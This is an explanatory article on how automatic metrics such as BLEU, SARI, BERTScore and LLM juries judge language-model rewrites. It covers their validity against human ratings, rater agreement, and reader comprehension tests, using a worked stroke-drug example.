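# How well automatic metrics judge rewrites made by language models, and when measures without a human reference mislead

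## What is an automatic score of a rewrite supposed to measure?

Large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text, now reword, simplify and correct much of what people write. An automatic metric gives such a text a numerical score without a person reading it. Researchers use these scores to compare models and choose among outputs, because human ratings take time and money. The *original* is the text given to the model, the *rewrite* is the model's new version, and a *reference* is a person's rewrite of the same original, used as a standard for judging the model's. A *reference-based* metric needs a reference, and a *reference-free* metric does not. Hardly anyone has a reference when a model rewrites an email or a patient leaflet, so scores of everyday model output are mostly reference-free.

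### Three tasks and the qualities they call for

According to *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a good paraphrase has the same meaning as the original but different wording or syntax. This difference, called *lexical divergence*, is required in paraphrasing but not in translation.

*Evaluating Document Simplification* (Cripwell, Legrand and Gardent, 2024) defines simplification as rewriting a text so that a wider audience can read and understand it, while keeping its central meaning. Typical steps are replacing rare words with common ones and splitting long sentences.

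Polishing is the least precisely defined of the three tasks. The user wants the same message in better form, and "better" can mean anything from correct grammar to a more professional tone. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, modelled a typical request as "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

All of these tasks require *meaning preservation* and *fluency*. Raters of simplifications also judge *simplicity*. *Rethinking Automatic Evaluation in Sentence Simplification* (2021) is typical in asking raters how fluent the text is, how well it expresses the original meaning, and to what extent it is easier to read and understand. Simplicity here is relative to the original, whereas *readability* is how easy a text is for a given reader, regardless of the original.

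A reader can judge a rewrite's fluency largely from the rewrite alone, but needs the original to judge whether it preserves the meaning, for example whether it has dropped a fact or reversed a relation. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) makes this point about machine translation, and it also applies to rewriting within one language.

### One sentence and three versions of it

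A single example will serve for all the metrics that follow.

- Original: "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke in some older patients."
- Faithful rewrite: "For some elderly people, the medicine might make a stroke less likely."
- Unfaithful rewrite: "The drug will reduce the risk of stroke in all older patients."
- Exact copy: the original again, word for word.

The unfaithful rewrite changes two words of the original, replacing "may" with "will" and "some" with "all". This turns a possible benefit for some patients into a certain benefit for every patient. A patient who relied on the new sentence would be surer of benefiting than the original justifies, so people who compare the two would reject the rewrite even though it is fluent. The faithful version changes most of the wording but leaves the reader with the same belief.

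Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five LLMs to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings, and between 37.5% and 64% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For example, a radiology report named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for the X-ray findings, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

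A language model can alter a writer's claim even when asked only for light editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models student essays together with an expert's comments. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so America is perhaps not ready for them. Asked to correct only the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and it dropped the "perhaps".

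Instructions for raters do not always cover such errors. The guide for *DETECT* (2025), a metric for German simplifications, has five levels for meaning preservation, from 100 down to 0. It describes the top four in terms of omissions and additions, and mentions discrepancies only in the lowest. The unfaithful stroke sentence strengthens a claim without omitting or adding a topic, so a rater using this guide would have to decide alone how much to lower the score.

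### Where the qualities conflict

*Semantic Structural Evaluation for Text Simplification* (2018) discusses the extreme case of an exact copy, which preserves meaning perfectly and simplifies nothing. Among the simplification systems in that study, those whose output people rated as simpler tended to get worse ratings for leaving nothing out. The rank correlation was −0.77, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The correlation between simplicity and adding nothing was −0.43, which could be due to chance.

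Professional editors also trade some meaning preservation for simplicity. Cripwell and colleagues compared four simplification systems with the editors of Newsela, a collection of news articles that editors have rewritten for several reading levels. The editors' versions came closer to the intended level than any system's, but scored slightly lower than every system's on automatic measures of meaning preservation. Cripwell and colleagues assume that the editors' versions are faithful enough, and they take the systems' higher scores as a sign that the systems edited too cautiously. Simplicity and meaning preservation don't always conflict, though. When people rated the same systems on Wikipedia paragraphs, one system came last on both, in many cases because it had deleted the whole paragraph.

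Dahan, Toledano and colleagues (2026), in *Translate or Simplify First*, found a similar tension in LLM output. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, translate and simplify texts from English to French and from French to English. When a single prompt asked for both, raters saw little information removed (at most 1.20 on a scale from 1 to 5) and little gain in simplicity (at most 0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2). When one prompt asked for a translation and a second asked the model to simplify it, simplicity rose as high as 0.83 and removal as high as 1.74. The raters agreed only modestly, and least on simplicity and added information.

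A paraphrase should keep the original meaning but use new words, and these goals conflict because each substitution could change the claim. Among paraphrases about equally similar in meaning to the original, Shen and colleagues found almost no relation between how much the wording differed and how raters scored them. They explain this as a threshold effect, in which raters mark down a paraphrase that barely changes the wording, but changes beyond a certain distance don't raise the score further.

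When a model polishes a text, it is hard to say what counts as part of the meaning. Chen and Chen measured how well a trained classifier could still rank messages by hostility, politeness and other signals after a model had polished them, relative to its success on the originals. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 98 to 100% of the sentiment and topic signals remained, but only 67% of the politeness signal and 42% of the toxicity signal. The model turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. The sender may welcome that change, but a moderator looking for hostile users has lost the evidence. They could therefore disagree about whether the rewrite kept the meaning, and a single score cannot reflect both judgments.

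### What a metric takes as input

Some metrics count the words two texts share. Others compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to words or texts so that those used in similar ways get similar numbers. A third group tests for *entailment*, which holds when the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, if a drug will reduce the risk in all older patients, it follows that it may do so in some, but the reverse doesn't follow. Finally, an *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to rate or approve a text. Belem and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as their judge. It receives the original and the rewrite without labels and picks the more certain one, then repeats the comparison with the order reversed.

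What a metric can measure depends more on its inputs than on how it computes a score. *UniTE* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts translation metrics into those that compare the output with a reference, those that compare it with the source text, and those that use both. Rewriting adds a fourth class of metrics, such as readability formulas, that need only the rewrite.

| Inputs besides the rewrite | Example | Basis of the score |
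|---|---|---|
| Reference only | BLEU | word sequences that the rewrite shares with the reference |
| Original plus reference | SARI | words that the rewrite keeps, adds and deletes |
| Original only | SummaC | entailment between sentences of the original and of the rewrite |
| None | Flesch-Kincaid grade level | sentence length and syllables per word |

A metric's class depends on how a researcher uses it as much as on its formula. Shen and colleagues ran each of their similarity metrics twice, once against the reference and once against the original. Cripwell and colleagues computed BLEU against the original to show how little a system had edited. *Simplicity Level Estimate (SLE)* (Cripwell, 2023) presents a learned score that can rate a sentence alone or measure how much simpler it is than the original.

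A metric can also receive an input that has little influence on its score. COMET, a translation metric, receives the source text, the translation and a reference. Gain and colleagues kept good translations fixed and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated one. For German into English, the wrong source lowered the average score from 0.89 to 0.85, and the wrong reference lowered it to 0.43. COMET's inputs place it in the second row of the table, but it behaves much like a metric from the first.

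Relying heavily on a reference is risky because a reference is one acceptable version among many. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected." A human translator may have to decide whose proposal it was. A metric that compares only with that translation will penalise an output that keeps the ambiguity of the source.

"Reference-free" covers both kinds of metric in the last two rows of the table. Writers do not always distinguish between these kinds, which fail in different ways. Cripwell and colleagues call SummaC "reference-less" because it compares the output with the original rather than with a reference. Belem and colleagues use the same word for scorers that rate each text by itself.

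- A metric that compares the rewrite with the original has only their relation to go on. If it measures similarity, the exact copy of the stroke sentence gets the top mark, and a faithful rewrite in new words may lose to an unfaithful one in old words.
- A metric that takes only the rewrite cannot detect a change of meaning at all. Nothing in "The drug will reduce the risk of stroke in all older patients" reveals that the original was more cautious. Belem and colleagues tested scorers that estimate the certainty of one text at a time. These gave nearly everything a high score, which left little room to register a shift from moderate to strong certainty.

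Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto found in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) that metrics for summaries and dialogue may appear to work partly because they track word overlap, length, or perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Length and perplexity depend only on the output, so even a metric that receives the input can end up scoring something that has little to do with the input. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth argue more broadly that reference-free scoring amounts to using one text-generating model to grade another, and that it is biased towards models that resemble the grader. They recommend using these metrics for diagnosis but not to measure progress.

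### Validity and correlation

A metric is *valid* if it measures the quality it is named for. Testing theory calls this construct validity, the degree to which scores reasonably reflect the intended quality, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies the idea to generated text. Scores from valid metrics should therefore correlate when the metrics measure the same quality, but not when they measure unrelated ones.

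Researchers often assume that automatic metrics are valid. According to the survey *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), they sometimes treat similarity scores as stand-ins for human quality ratings, although findings suggest that the two should not be conflated. In *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision* (2025), Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues point out that common metrics mainly capture similarity, while an author who revises a paragraph wants to improve it. Text simplification has no settled definition of quality. In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025), Cardon and Doğruöz compared more than a thousand readability measures with human ratings and automatic metrics. They found mostly poor agreement among the three and conclude that the field must first define what it is trying to measure.

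One direct way to test a score's validity is to alter a text on purpose and see how the score changes. *AutoMetrics* (2025) checks whether a score falls when an LLM degrades an output and holds steady under changes that should not affect the quality being measured. Likewise, with the stroke sentences, a score of meaning preservation should hold steady for the faithful rewrite and fall for the unfaithful one.

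The more common test is correlation with human ratings. Suppose people rate how well five rewrites preserve the original meaning, from 1 to 5, and also answer yes or no to whether each one preserves it.

| Rewrite | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Keeps the meaning? | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Metric score | 10 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 90 |

Each of the usual coefficients runs from −1 through 0 (no relation of the kind it measures) to 1.

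- Pearson's coefficient measures how close the points come to a straight line. Here it is 0.86, because A's score is so far below the rest.
- Spearman's is Pearson's coefficient on the ranks. Only C and D have changed places, and the value is 0.90.
- Kendall's counts pairs. Of the ten possible pairs, the metric orders nine as people do and one the other way, so the value is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.
- The point-biserial coefficient is Pearson's with the yes/no answers coded as 1 and 0. Here it is 0.79.

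All four coefficients depend on how reliable the human ratings are, but not on how high the metric's scores are. Dividing every metric score in the example by ten and adding 90 gives 91, 96, 98, 97 and 99. The coefficients don't change, but rewrite A, which people rated worst, now scores 91 out of 100.

A high score does not necessarily mean that people would approve of a rewrite. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) compares original articles with polished versions using cosine similarity, a standard measure of how close two lists of numbers are. It treats any similarity above 90% as a sign that the polished article kept its meaning. But even a metric that ranks rewrites much as people do could score all of them above that cutoff, including the ones people reject. To justify a cutoff, a researcher has to show that the rejected rewrites fall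 below it.

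## How are metrics checked against people, and how reliable are the people?

Researchers call a test of a metric against human ratings a *meta-evaluation*. It usually has four steps.

1. Collect rewrites of many originals from several systems.
2. Show people each original with its rewrite, ask a fixed question, and average several people's answers.
3. Compute the metric's score for each rewrite.
4. Correlate the scores with the averaged ratings.

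Researchers can correlate metric scores with human ratings at the level of sentences or systems. In a sentence-level correlation, each rewrite is one data point, and a high value means the metric can help choose between two rewrites. In a system-level correlation, each system is one data point, with its scores and ratings averaged over its rewrites. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a metric may rank systems well and still be a poor guide to individual sentences. But a system-level test often has ten data points or fewer, so one unusual system can change the result.

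### Simplicity-DA

*The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, 2021) was the first meta-evaluation of simplification metrics to compare results across different groups of rewrites. Its data set, Simplicity-DA, has 600 simplified Wikipedia sentences, 100 from each of six systems built before LLMs became the main approach to the task. It excludes exact copies of the original sentences.

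Crowd workers rated each rewrite from 0 to 100 on fluency, meaning preservation and simplicity. The simplicity rating measured how much they agreed that the rewrite was easier to understand than the original. Some workers habitually give higher ratings than others, so the researchers converted each rating to the number of standard deviations above or below that worker's average. They then averaged the 15 ratings for each rewrite.

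They also split the 600 rewrites into a lower and a higher half by simplicity rating and recalculated the correlations. BERTScore uses embeddings to match each word of the rewrite with the most similar word in a reference. The values are absolute Pearson coefficients.

| Metric | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half | All 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.512 | 0.287 | 0.617 |
| BLEU | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.496 |
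| SARI | 0.336 | 0.139 | 0.359 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade level | 0.272 | 0.093 | 0.117 |

Every metric was less reliable on the better rewrites. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that a low score from some metrics is a sign of a bad simplification, but a high score does not show that a simplification is good. For example, one system shortened "In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State and was victorious" by deleting the last three words, so the reader no longer learns that Culver won. BERTScore gave this rewrite 0.984 out of 1, because nearly all of its words also occur in one of the references.

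The question raters are asked also matters. For an older data set, raters counted the successful paraphrases in each rewrite. SARI had the highest correlation with their counts, at 0.331, compared with 0.241 for BERTScore precision. The two data sets also differ in their systems and references, so the question may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a reported correlation with "human judgments of simplicity" is hard to interpret without knowing what raters were asked.

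### Why a metric can pass on poor rewrites and fail on good ones

Arithmetic alone explains part of the drop in the table. Suppose people rate eight rewrites from 1 to 8, and a metric misses every rating by exactly one point.

| Rewrite | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Metric score | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

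The correlation is 0.90 across all eight rewrites but 0.60 across the best four, E to H, although the metric's errors are no larger. The best four differ by at most three points, compared with up to seven across all eight, so an error of one point lowers the correlation more. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*.

In the example, the worst four also give 0.60. In Simplicity-DA, the correlations for BERTScore, BLEU and SARI are lower in both halves than in the full set, as the arithmetic predicts, but they drop much further in the higher-rated half. Restriction of range would explain the larger drop only if the good rewrites were much closer together in quality than the bad ones. Alva-Manchego and colleagues suggest another cause. A few well-chosen changes often make a sentence easier, while the rest can stay as it was. Similarity to a reference then mostly reflects the unchanged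 part, so a rewrite that missed the useful changes can score almost as well as one that made them.

Most LLM output belongs with the better rewrites. *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (Liu, Nam and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rewrite from Simplicity-DA that begins with a comma and says only that "the stylebook is updated", leaving out the Associated Press and the fact that the update is annual. Current models rarely write such broken sentences. Much of a metric's 0.6 could come from detecting them, which is of little help in choosing between two fluent LLM rewrites.

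### How far raters agree

Human ratings are themselves measurements with errors. The usual check is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which for a single rater is the share of all the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the texts:

ICC = text variance / (text variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

Rater variance comes from some people being stricter than others, and leftover variance comes from any other disagreement. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that all raters give each text the same number. An ICC near 0 means that a rating gives almost no information about the text.

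Liu and colleagues computed ICCs for older simplification benchmarks. For Newsela-Likert, which holds 500 simplifications of news sentences, the ICC was 0.153 for fluency, 0.213 for meaning preservation and only 0.054 for simplicity. For SimpEval2022, which includes output from GPT-3.5, the ICC of a single overall rating was 0.228. Alva-Manchego and colleagues calculated a somewhat higher ICC, 0.386, for their own Simplicity-DA.

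Averaging over several raters reduces the noise in individual ratings. If the agreement between single raters is r, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of an average over k raters at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For Simplicity-DA, with 15 raters at 0.386, that is about 0.90. A metric's expected correlation with such an average is at most the square root of its reliability, here about 0.95. SARI's correlation of 0.359 is far below that, so rating noise alone can't explain it. For simplicity on Newsela-Likert, the same formula gives about 70 raters per sentence to reach a reliability of 0.8. With only a handful of raters, even a perfect measure of simplicity would correlate only moderately with their average rating.

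In response, Liu and colleagues built a new benchmark, SynthSimpliEval. It starts from 260 complicated sentences, 60 from SimpEval2022 and 200 that an LLM wrote on subjects such as architecture and anthropology. Four versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), simplified each sentence, producing 1,040 rewrites. Three experts in language technology rated 80 of these using the same instructions. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.671.

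The researchers credit clear instructions, a well-defined scale and better sentence pairs. But the range of quality may also matter, because an ICC falls when the texts are similar in quality. If the disagreement among raters has a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.67 for texts with a variance of 2 and 0.20 for texts with a variance of 0.25. Equally careful raters would therefore get a higher ICC on a mixed set of rewrites than on a uniform one, and a 1-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model together produce quite a mixed set. LLM raters in the same study also agreed less on SimpEval2022 (0.320) than on SynthSimpliEval (0.619), which clearer instructions for people cannot explain. The range of quality does not explain everything, though, since Newsela-Likert contains many poor rewrites and its human raters still hardly agreed.

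### Model size as a stand-in for quality

Expert ratings are expensive, and Liu and colleagues had them for only 80 rewrites. For the other 960, they used model size as a substitute, assuming that larger models simplify better. The 80 ratings support this assumption, with a Spearman correlation of 0.759 between rating and size. They then tested each metric by checking whether it gave higher scores to the output of larger models.

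The proposed automatic rater is a jury of seven LLMs, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. Each scores a rewrite from 1 to 5, and the jury's score is the average. Agreement among the seven (ICC 0.619) was close to that among the human experts, and the three strongest models reached 0.754. The jury's average also followed model size better than any single member's scores did.

LLMs in a jury can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Seven copies of one model would agree almost perfectly, including on their mistakes, and different LLMs may also share mistakes because they learn from much the same text. On Newsela-Likert the LLMs had an ICC of 0.640 for simplicity, while people had 0.054. We can't tell from the ICC whether the models apply a sensible standard more consistently than crowd workers do, or share a habit, such as a preference for short common words,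 that some readers would not endorse.

The jury's correlation with model size is only weak evidence that it agrees with people, because two rankings that each correlate with a third need not correlate much with each other. One judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, correlated with size at 0.626 in its standard set-up, while the experts correlated with size at 0.759. If both figures held for the same rewrites, the correlation between this judge and the experts could be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.98. A value near the bottom is unlikely, but the comparison with size does not rule it out. The researchers also chose the jury's prompt and settings partly by how well the marks followed size, so a good correlation with size partly reflects that choice. A later section covers how closely the verdicts of LLM judges match those of people.

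Model size also doesn't measure the quality of individual rewrites. Every rewrite by the 70-billion-parameter model gets the same label, whether or not it distorts the original. One original in the benchmark reports a significant correlation between long-term cannabis use and changes in attention and memory. Its simplification says that using cannabis for a long time "might change how your brain works", which turns a correlation into a possible cause. A metric could rank all four models perfectly without detecting such a change.

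### Asking readers questions instead

A reader may rate a rewrite as clear and still come away with a false belief, so Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, tested what people could answer after reading. They took 60 paragraphs from Guardian articles, each with three multiple-choice questions on the content of the original. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones that represent increasingly serious misreadings. They added a fifth option for questions that the text does not support.

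In one study, 112 native speakers of English each read six paragraphs, which could be originals, simplifications by human editors, or the output of one of nine automatic systems. One reader answered each question in each of the eleven versions, giving 1,980 answers.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% |
| Simplified by editors | 77.2% |
| Best system (MUSS, supervised) | 76.1% |
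| ChatGPT | 74.4% |
| Worst system (Keep It Simple) | 20.5% |

The test clearly identifies the worst system, which cut the paragraphs from 137 words to 74 on average, but it cannot separate the versions near the top. The gap between the original and ChatGPT's version is seven questions out of 180, which could easily be due to chance. The original and the editors' version score about the same because fluent readers had little trouble with either. For these readers, the test measures whether a rewrite kept the information, not whether it made the text easier to read.

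Agrawal and Carpuat stress that readers marked at least 14% of the questions as unanswerable even for the best system. But readers of the human-written texts also marked 12 to 14% as unanswerable, often where the answer took a complicated inference. A fairer measure uses only the questions that readers could answer from both human-written versions. Readers of the systems' output found 53 to 92% of those answerable, so even the best system seems to have lost some information, though part of its 8% shortfall may come from differences between readers.

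A comprehension test can reveal an error in a rewrite only if one of its questions covers that error. Someone who read that the drug "will reduce the risk of stroke in all older patients" would fail a question about who benefits but pass one about which illness the drug prevents.

The same study shows that system-level correlations can depend heavily on a single system. Agrawal and Carpuat correlated several metrics with the share of correct answers for the nine systems, then repeated the analysis without the outlier, Keep It Simple. The coefficient went from −0.16 to −0.66 for the number of edits between a rewrite and its original, and from 0.31 to 0.01 for BERTScore's combined score against the editors' version. SARI's coefficient changed little, from 0.73 to 0.78. With eight systems, a Spearman coefficient below about 0.74 is not significant at the usual 5% level, so SARI is the only metric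 there with a dependable result. This does not conflict with SARI's weak 0.359 on Simplicity-DA, because that test measured the ease of single sentences, while this one ranked systems by how much readers understood.

### Do LLM rewrites help readers, and do readers know?

Later studies gave readers rewrites by newer models, and most found gains over the original. In the largest, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, simplifications by a Gemini model, or both, and then asked them five-option multiple-choice questions. Simplification raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points.

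Simplifying medical reports can improve readers' comprehension a lot or very little. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, 2026) gave 576 people at a German hospital one of five reports, either as the doctor wrote it or as ChatGPT simplified it. For an MRI report, correct answers rose from 53.7% with the original to 80.3% with the simplified version. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (*Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, 2026) tested a different MRI report on 803 American crowd workers, who averaged 5.78 correct answers out of 7 with the simplified version and 5.61 with the original.

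Differences in how well readers understood the original texts probably explain much of this spread. Alarifi and colleagues' readers, most of whom had a university degree, answered 80% of the questions correctly from the original, so simplification could add little. Guidroz and colleagues saw larger gains on questions that few people had answered correctly from the original. The two hospital-report studies also each used very few texts. Stephan and colleagues first checked that their chosen simplifications had kept all the medical content, so their result applies to rewrites that passed that check.

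Readers' impressions only loosely match these gains. In the Google study, people who read simplified texts also felt more confident about literature and biology, two fields without a reported gain in correct answers. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a good proxy for comprehension. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, which covers two randomized experiments, reports higher perceived understanding after simplification and calls for tests of actual knowledge.

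The clearest conflict between ratings and tests comes from summaries of medical research for lay readers. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, took 50 scientific abstracts with human-written summaries and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each under different instructions. The 150 crowd workers rated the GPT-4 summaries, on average, about as simple, coherent and faithful as the human ones, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human ones. This result is compatible with the gains in the other studies, which compared rewrites with the original texts.

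It is less certain that people who rate a summary highly also understand it better. In Guo and colleagues' data, higher ratings on all five qualities went with slightly more correct answers. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of consent forms in Romania, found a moderate correlation between how well people thought they understood and how well they did. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 lay readers rated expert summaries of health research and summaries that an LLM had tailored to their questions, and no correlation between ratings and test scores exceeded 0.08 in size. With 50 people, though, a measured correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true one as high as 0.35. At group level the two measures agreed, with the tailored summaries receiving better ratings and better test scores. But every reader saw the tailored summaries second, after a conversation with a chatbot,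 so tailoring may not be the only cause.

Guo and colleagues also checked ten automatic metrics against the test answers. They used the 459 of 1,346 responses that remained after they dropped the fastest and slowest quarters and everyone who failed an attention question. Only QAEval predicted correct answers after correction for multiple tests. It measures whether a program can use the summary to answer questions drawn from the reference. Its effect was 0.039 per standard deviation, about as large as the effects of the human ratings (0.037 to 0.048). BERTScore (0.011) and BLEU (0.007) had no detectable relation to what readers understood, and SARI's effect was slightly negative.

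## What do scores based on shared words reward?

BLEU and SARI are the most commonly used metrics in sentence simplification, according to Alva-Manchego and colleagues. Both count the words and short word sequences that a rewrite shares with other texts. Neither accounts for what the words mean.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It compares *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, BLEU computes the *n-gram precision*, the share of the rewrite's n-grams that also occur in the comparison text, normally one or more references. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs there. Against the stroke sentence, which contains "the" twice, a rewrite consisting of "the" twelve times would match only two words out of twelve. The score combines the four precisions:

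BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the *brevity penalty*. It is 1 if the rewrite is at least as long as the comparison text, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the comparison text and c that of the rewrite. Without it, the fragment "The drug may reduce the risk" would get a perfect score against the original, because all its n-grams occur there. The fragment has six words and the original has twelve, so the penalty lowers its score to exp(1 − 12/6), or about 0.37.

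BLEU can compare a rewrite with the original instead of a reference. This variant, often called *self-BLEU*, gives these results for the stroke sentences, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

| Version | Words | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| Unfaithful rewrite | 10 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 9 | 0.52 |
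| Faithful rewrite | 3 of 12 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

The faithful rewrite shares only "some", "the" and "stroke" with the original, and a single precision of zero makes the whole product zero. Researchers avoid these zeros by pooling the counts over a test set or by adding a small amount to each sentence's counts. Either method would raise the faithful rewrite's score slightly above 0 but leave it far below 0.52.

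Self-BLEU is a sensible measure of how little the wording changed, but it ranks the two rewrites in the wrong order by how well they preserve meaning. A low score does not show that a rewrite is a good paraphrase, since "The clinic opens at nine on weekdays" also gets 0.

*Edit distance* measures much the same thing more directly, by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Dividing that count by the length of the longer text gives a value from 0 to 1. If we count words, the unfaithful rewrite is 2 edits from the original (0.17) and the faithful one is 11 edits away (0.92). Software often counts characters instead. ParaScore, a paraphrase metric by Shen and colleagues, uses edit distance to reward new wording.

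### SARI

By 2016, simplification researchers were using BLEU as their main automatic score. In *Optimizing Statistical Machine Translation for Text Simplification* (2016), Xu, Napoles and colleagues argued that BLEU gives high scores to output that is close or identical to the original, especially when there are several references. People who simplify the same sentence leave much of it alone and change different parts. With enough references, almost every n-gram of the original appears in at least one of them, so nearly all of an unchanged copy counts as a match.

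Xu and colleagues designed SARI to give credit for the right changes. It compares the rewrite with both the original and the references, and it scores three operations separately:

- *Keep*: of the original's words, did the rewrite keep those that the reference kept?
- *Add*: did the rewrite add the new words that the reference added?
- *Delete*: were the words that the rewrite dropped also missing from the reference?

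SARI scores added and kept words with F1, which combines precision (the share of the rewrite's operations that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's operations that also appear in the rewrite). The 2016 formula uses precision alone for deletions. SARI is the average of these three scores. The full version also counts sequences of words.

Suppose a human editor simplified the stroke sentence as "The medicine may lower the risk of stroke in some older people" (Reference A). The editor kept nine of the original's words, deleted "drug", "reduce" and "patients", and added "medicine", "lower" and "people".

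The faithful rewrite, "For some elderly people, the medicine might make a stroke less likely", keeps three words of the original, all of which the editor also kept. For kept words, precision is therefore 3/3, recall is 3/9 and F1 is 0.50. The rewrite adds nine words, two of which ("people" and "medicine") are among the editor's three additions, so F1 for added words is 0.33. It deletes nine words, three of which the editor also deleted, so precision for deleted words is 0.33. The average of the two F1 scores and the deletion precision is 0.39.

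The table adds a fourth version, which has the same two errors as the unfaithful rewrite but uses the editor's words: "The medicine will lower the risk of stroke in all older people." It also shows the scores against a different human simplification, "Some older people might be less likely to have a stroke if they take the medicine" (Reference B).

| Version | BLEU, Reference A | SARI, Reference A | SARI, Reference B |
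|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unfaithful rewrite | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Unfaithful rewrite in the editor's words | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Faithful rewrite | 0 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

SARI corrects the fault that Xu and colleagues found in BLEU. The exact copy has the highest BLEU against Reference A but a low SARI against both references, because it adds and deletes nothing. SARI also scores the faithful rewrite above the first unfaithful one, though this has little to do with meaning. The unfaithful rewrite scores lower because it makes only two changes, neither of which the editor made. A version that uses the editor's words scores 0.74, nearly twice the score of the faithful rewrite. Replacing "may" with "will" lowers that score no more than any other mismatched word would.

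With Reference B, the faithful rewrite scores highest. Both references are acceptable simplifications, so the ranking depends on which one the test set contains. Including both would help, but people can simplify a sentence in far more ways than a test set can hold. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) warns that penalizing departures from a few references can exclude useful simplifications. This problem is worse for BLEU than for SARI. Against Reference B, BLEU gives all four versions 0 because none of them shares three consecutive words with the reference.

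The first evidence for SARI was narrow, covering 372 rewrites by four systems in the older data set where crowd workers counted successful paraphrases. The workers agreed only slightly (ICC 0.176). Alva-Manchego and colleagues point out that three of the four systems were very similar and that most rewrites averaged less than one successful paraphrase. They think SARI suits simplification by word replacement and that other operations need other measures.

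### What BLEU does to split sentences

Splitting a long sentence removes every n-gram that spanned the split point, and the new sentence often needs a repeated subject. Splitting therefore lowers BLEU unless a reference splits the sentence in the same way.

Sulem, Abend and Rappoport measured the effect in *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (2018). Four people split sentences from Xu and colleagues' test set. Two split as much as possible, and two split only where it made the sentence simpler. All four left a sentence alone if splitting would harm its grammar, fluency or meaning. Three native speakers rated the results for 70 originals. BLEU scores ran from 0 to 100 and were based on eight crowd-written references that contained no splits.

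| Version | BLEU | Meaning preservation (1–5) | Grammar (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged original | 94.63 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| Split by people | 73.03 | 4.70 | 4.43 |

Raters saw little difference between the two, but BLEU dropped by more than 21 points.

Sulem and colleagues also ranked six systems and the unchanged originals by BLEU and by human ratings. Without splitting, BLEU's rank correlation was 0.89 with meaning preservation and −0.59 with simplicity. After they added the human splits, the correlation with meaning preservation fell to 0.13, and the one with simplicity was −0.42. These rankings have only seven and twelve entries, and one of the twelve is the average of four others, so the exact values are uncertain.

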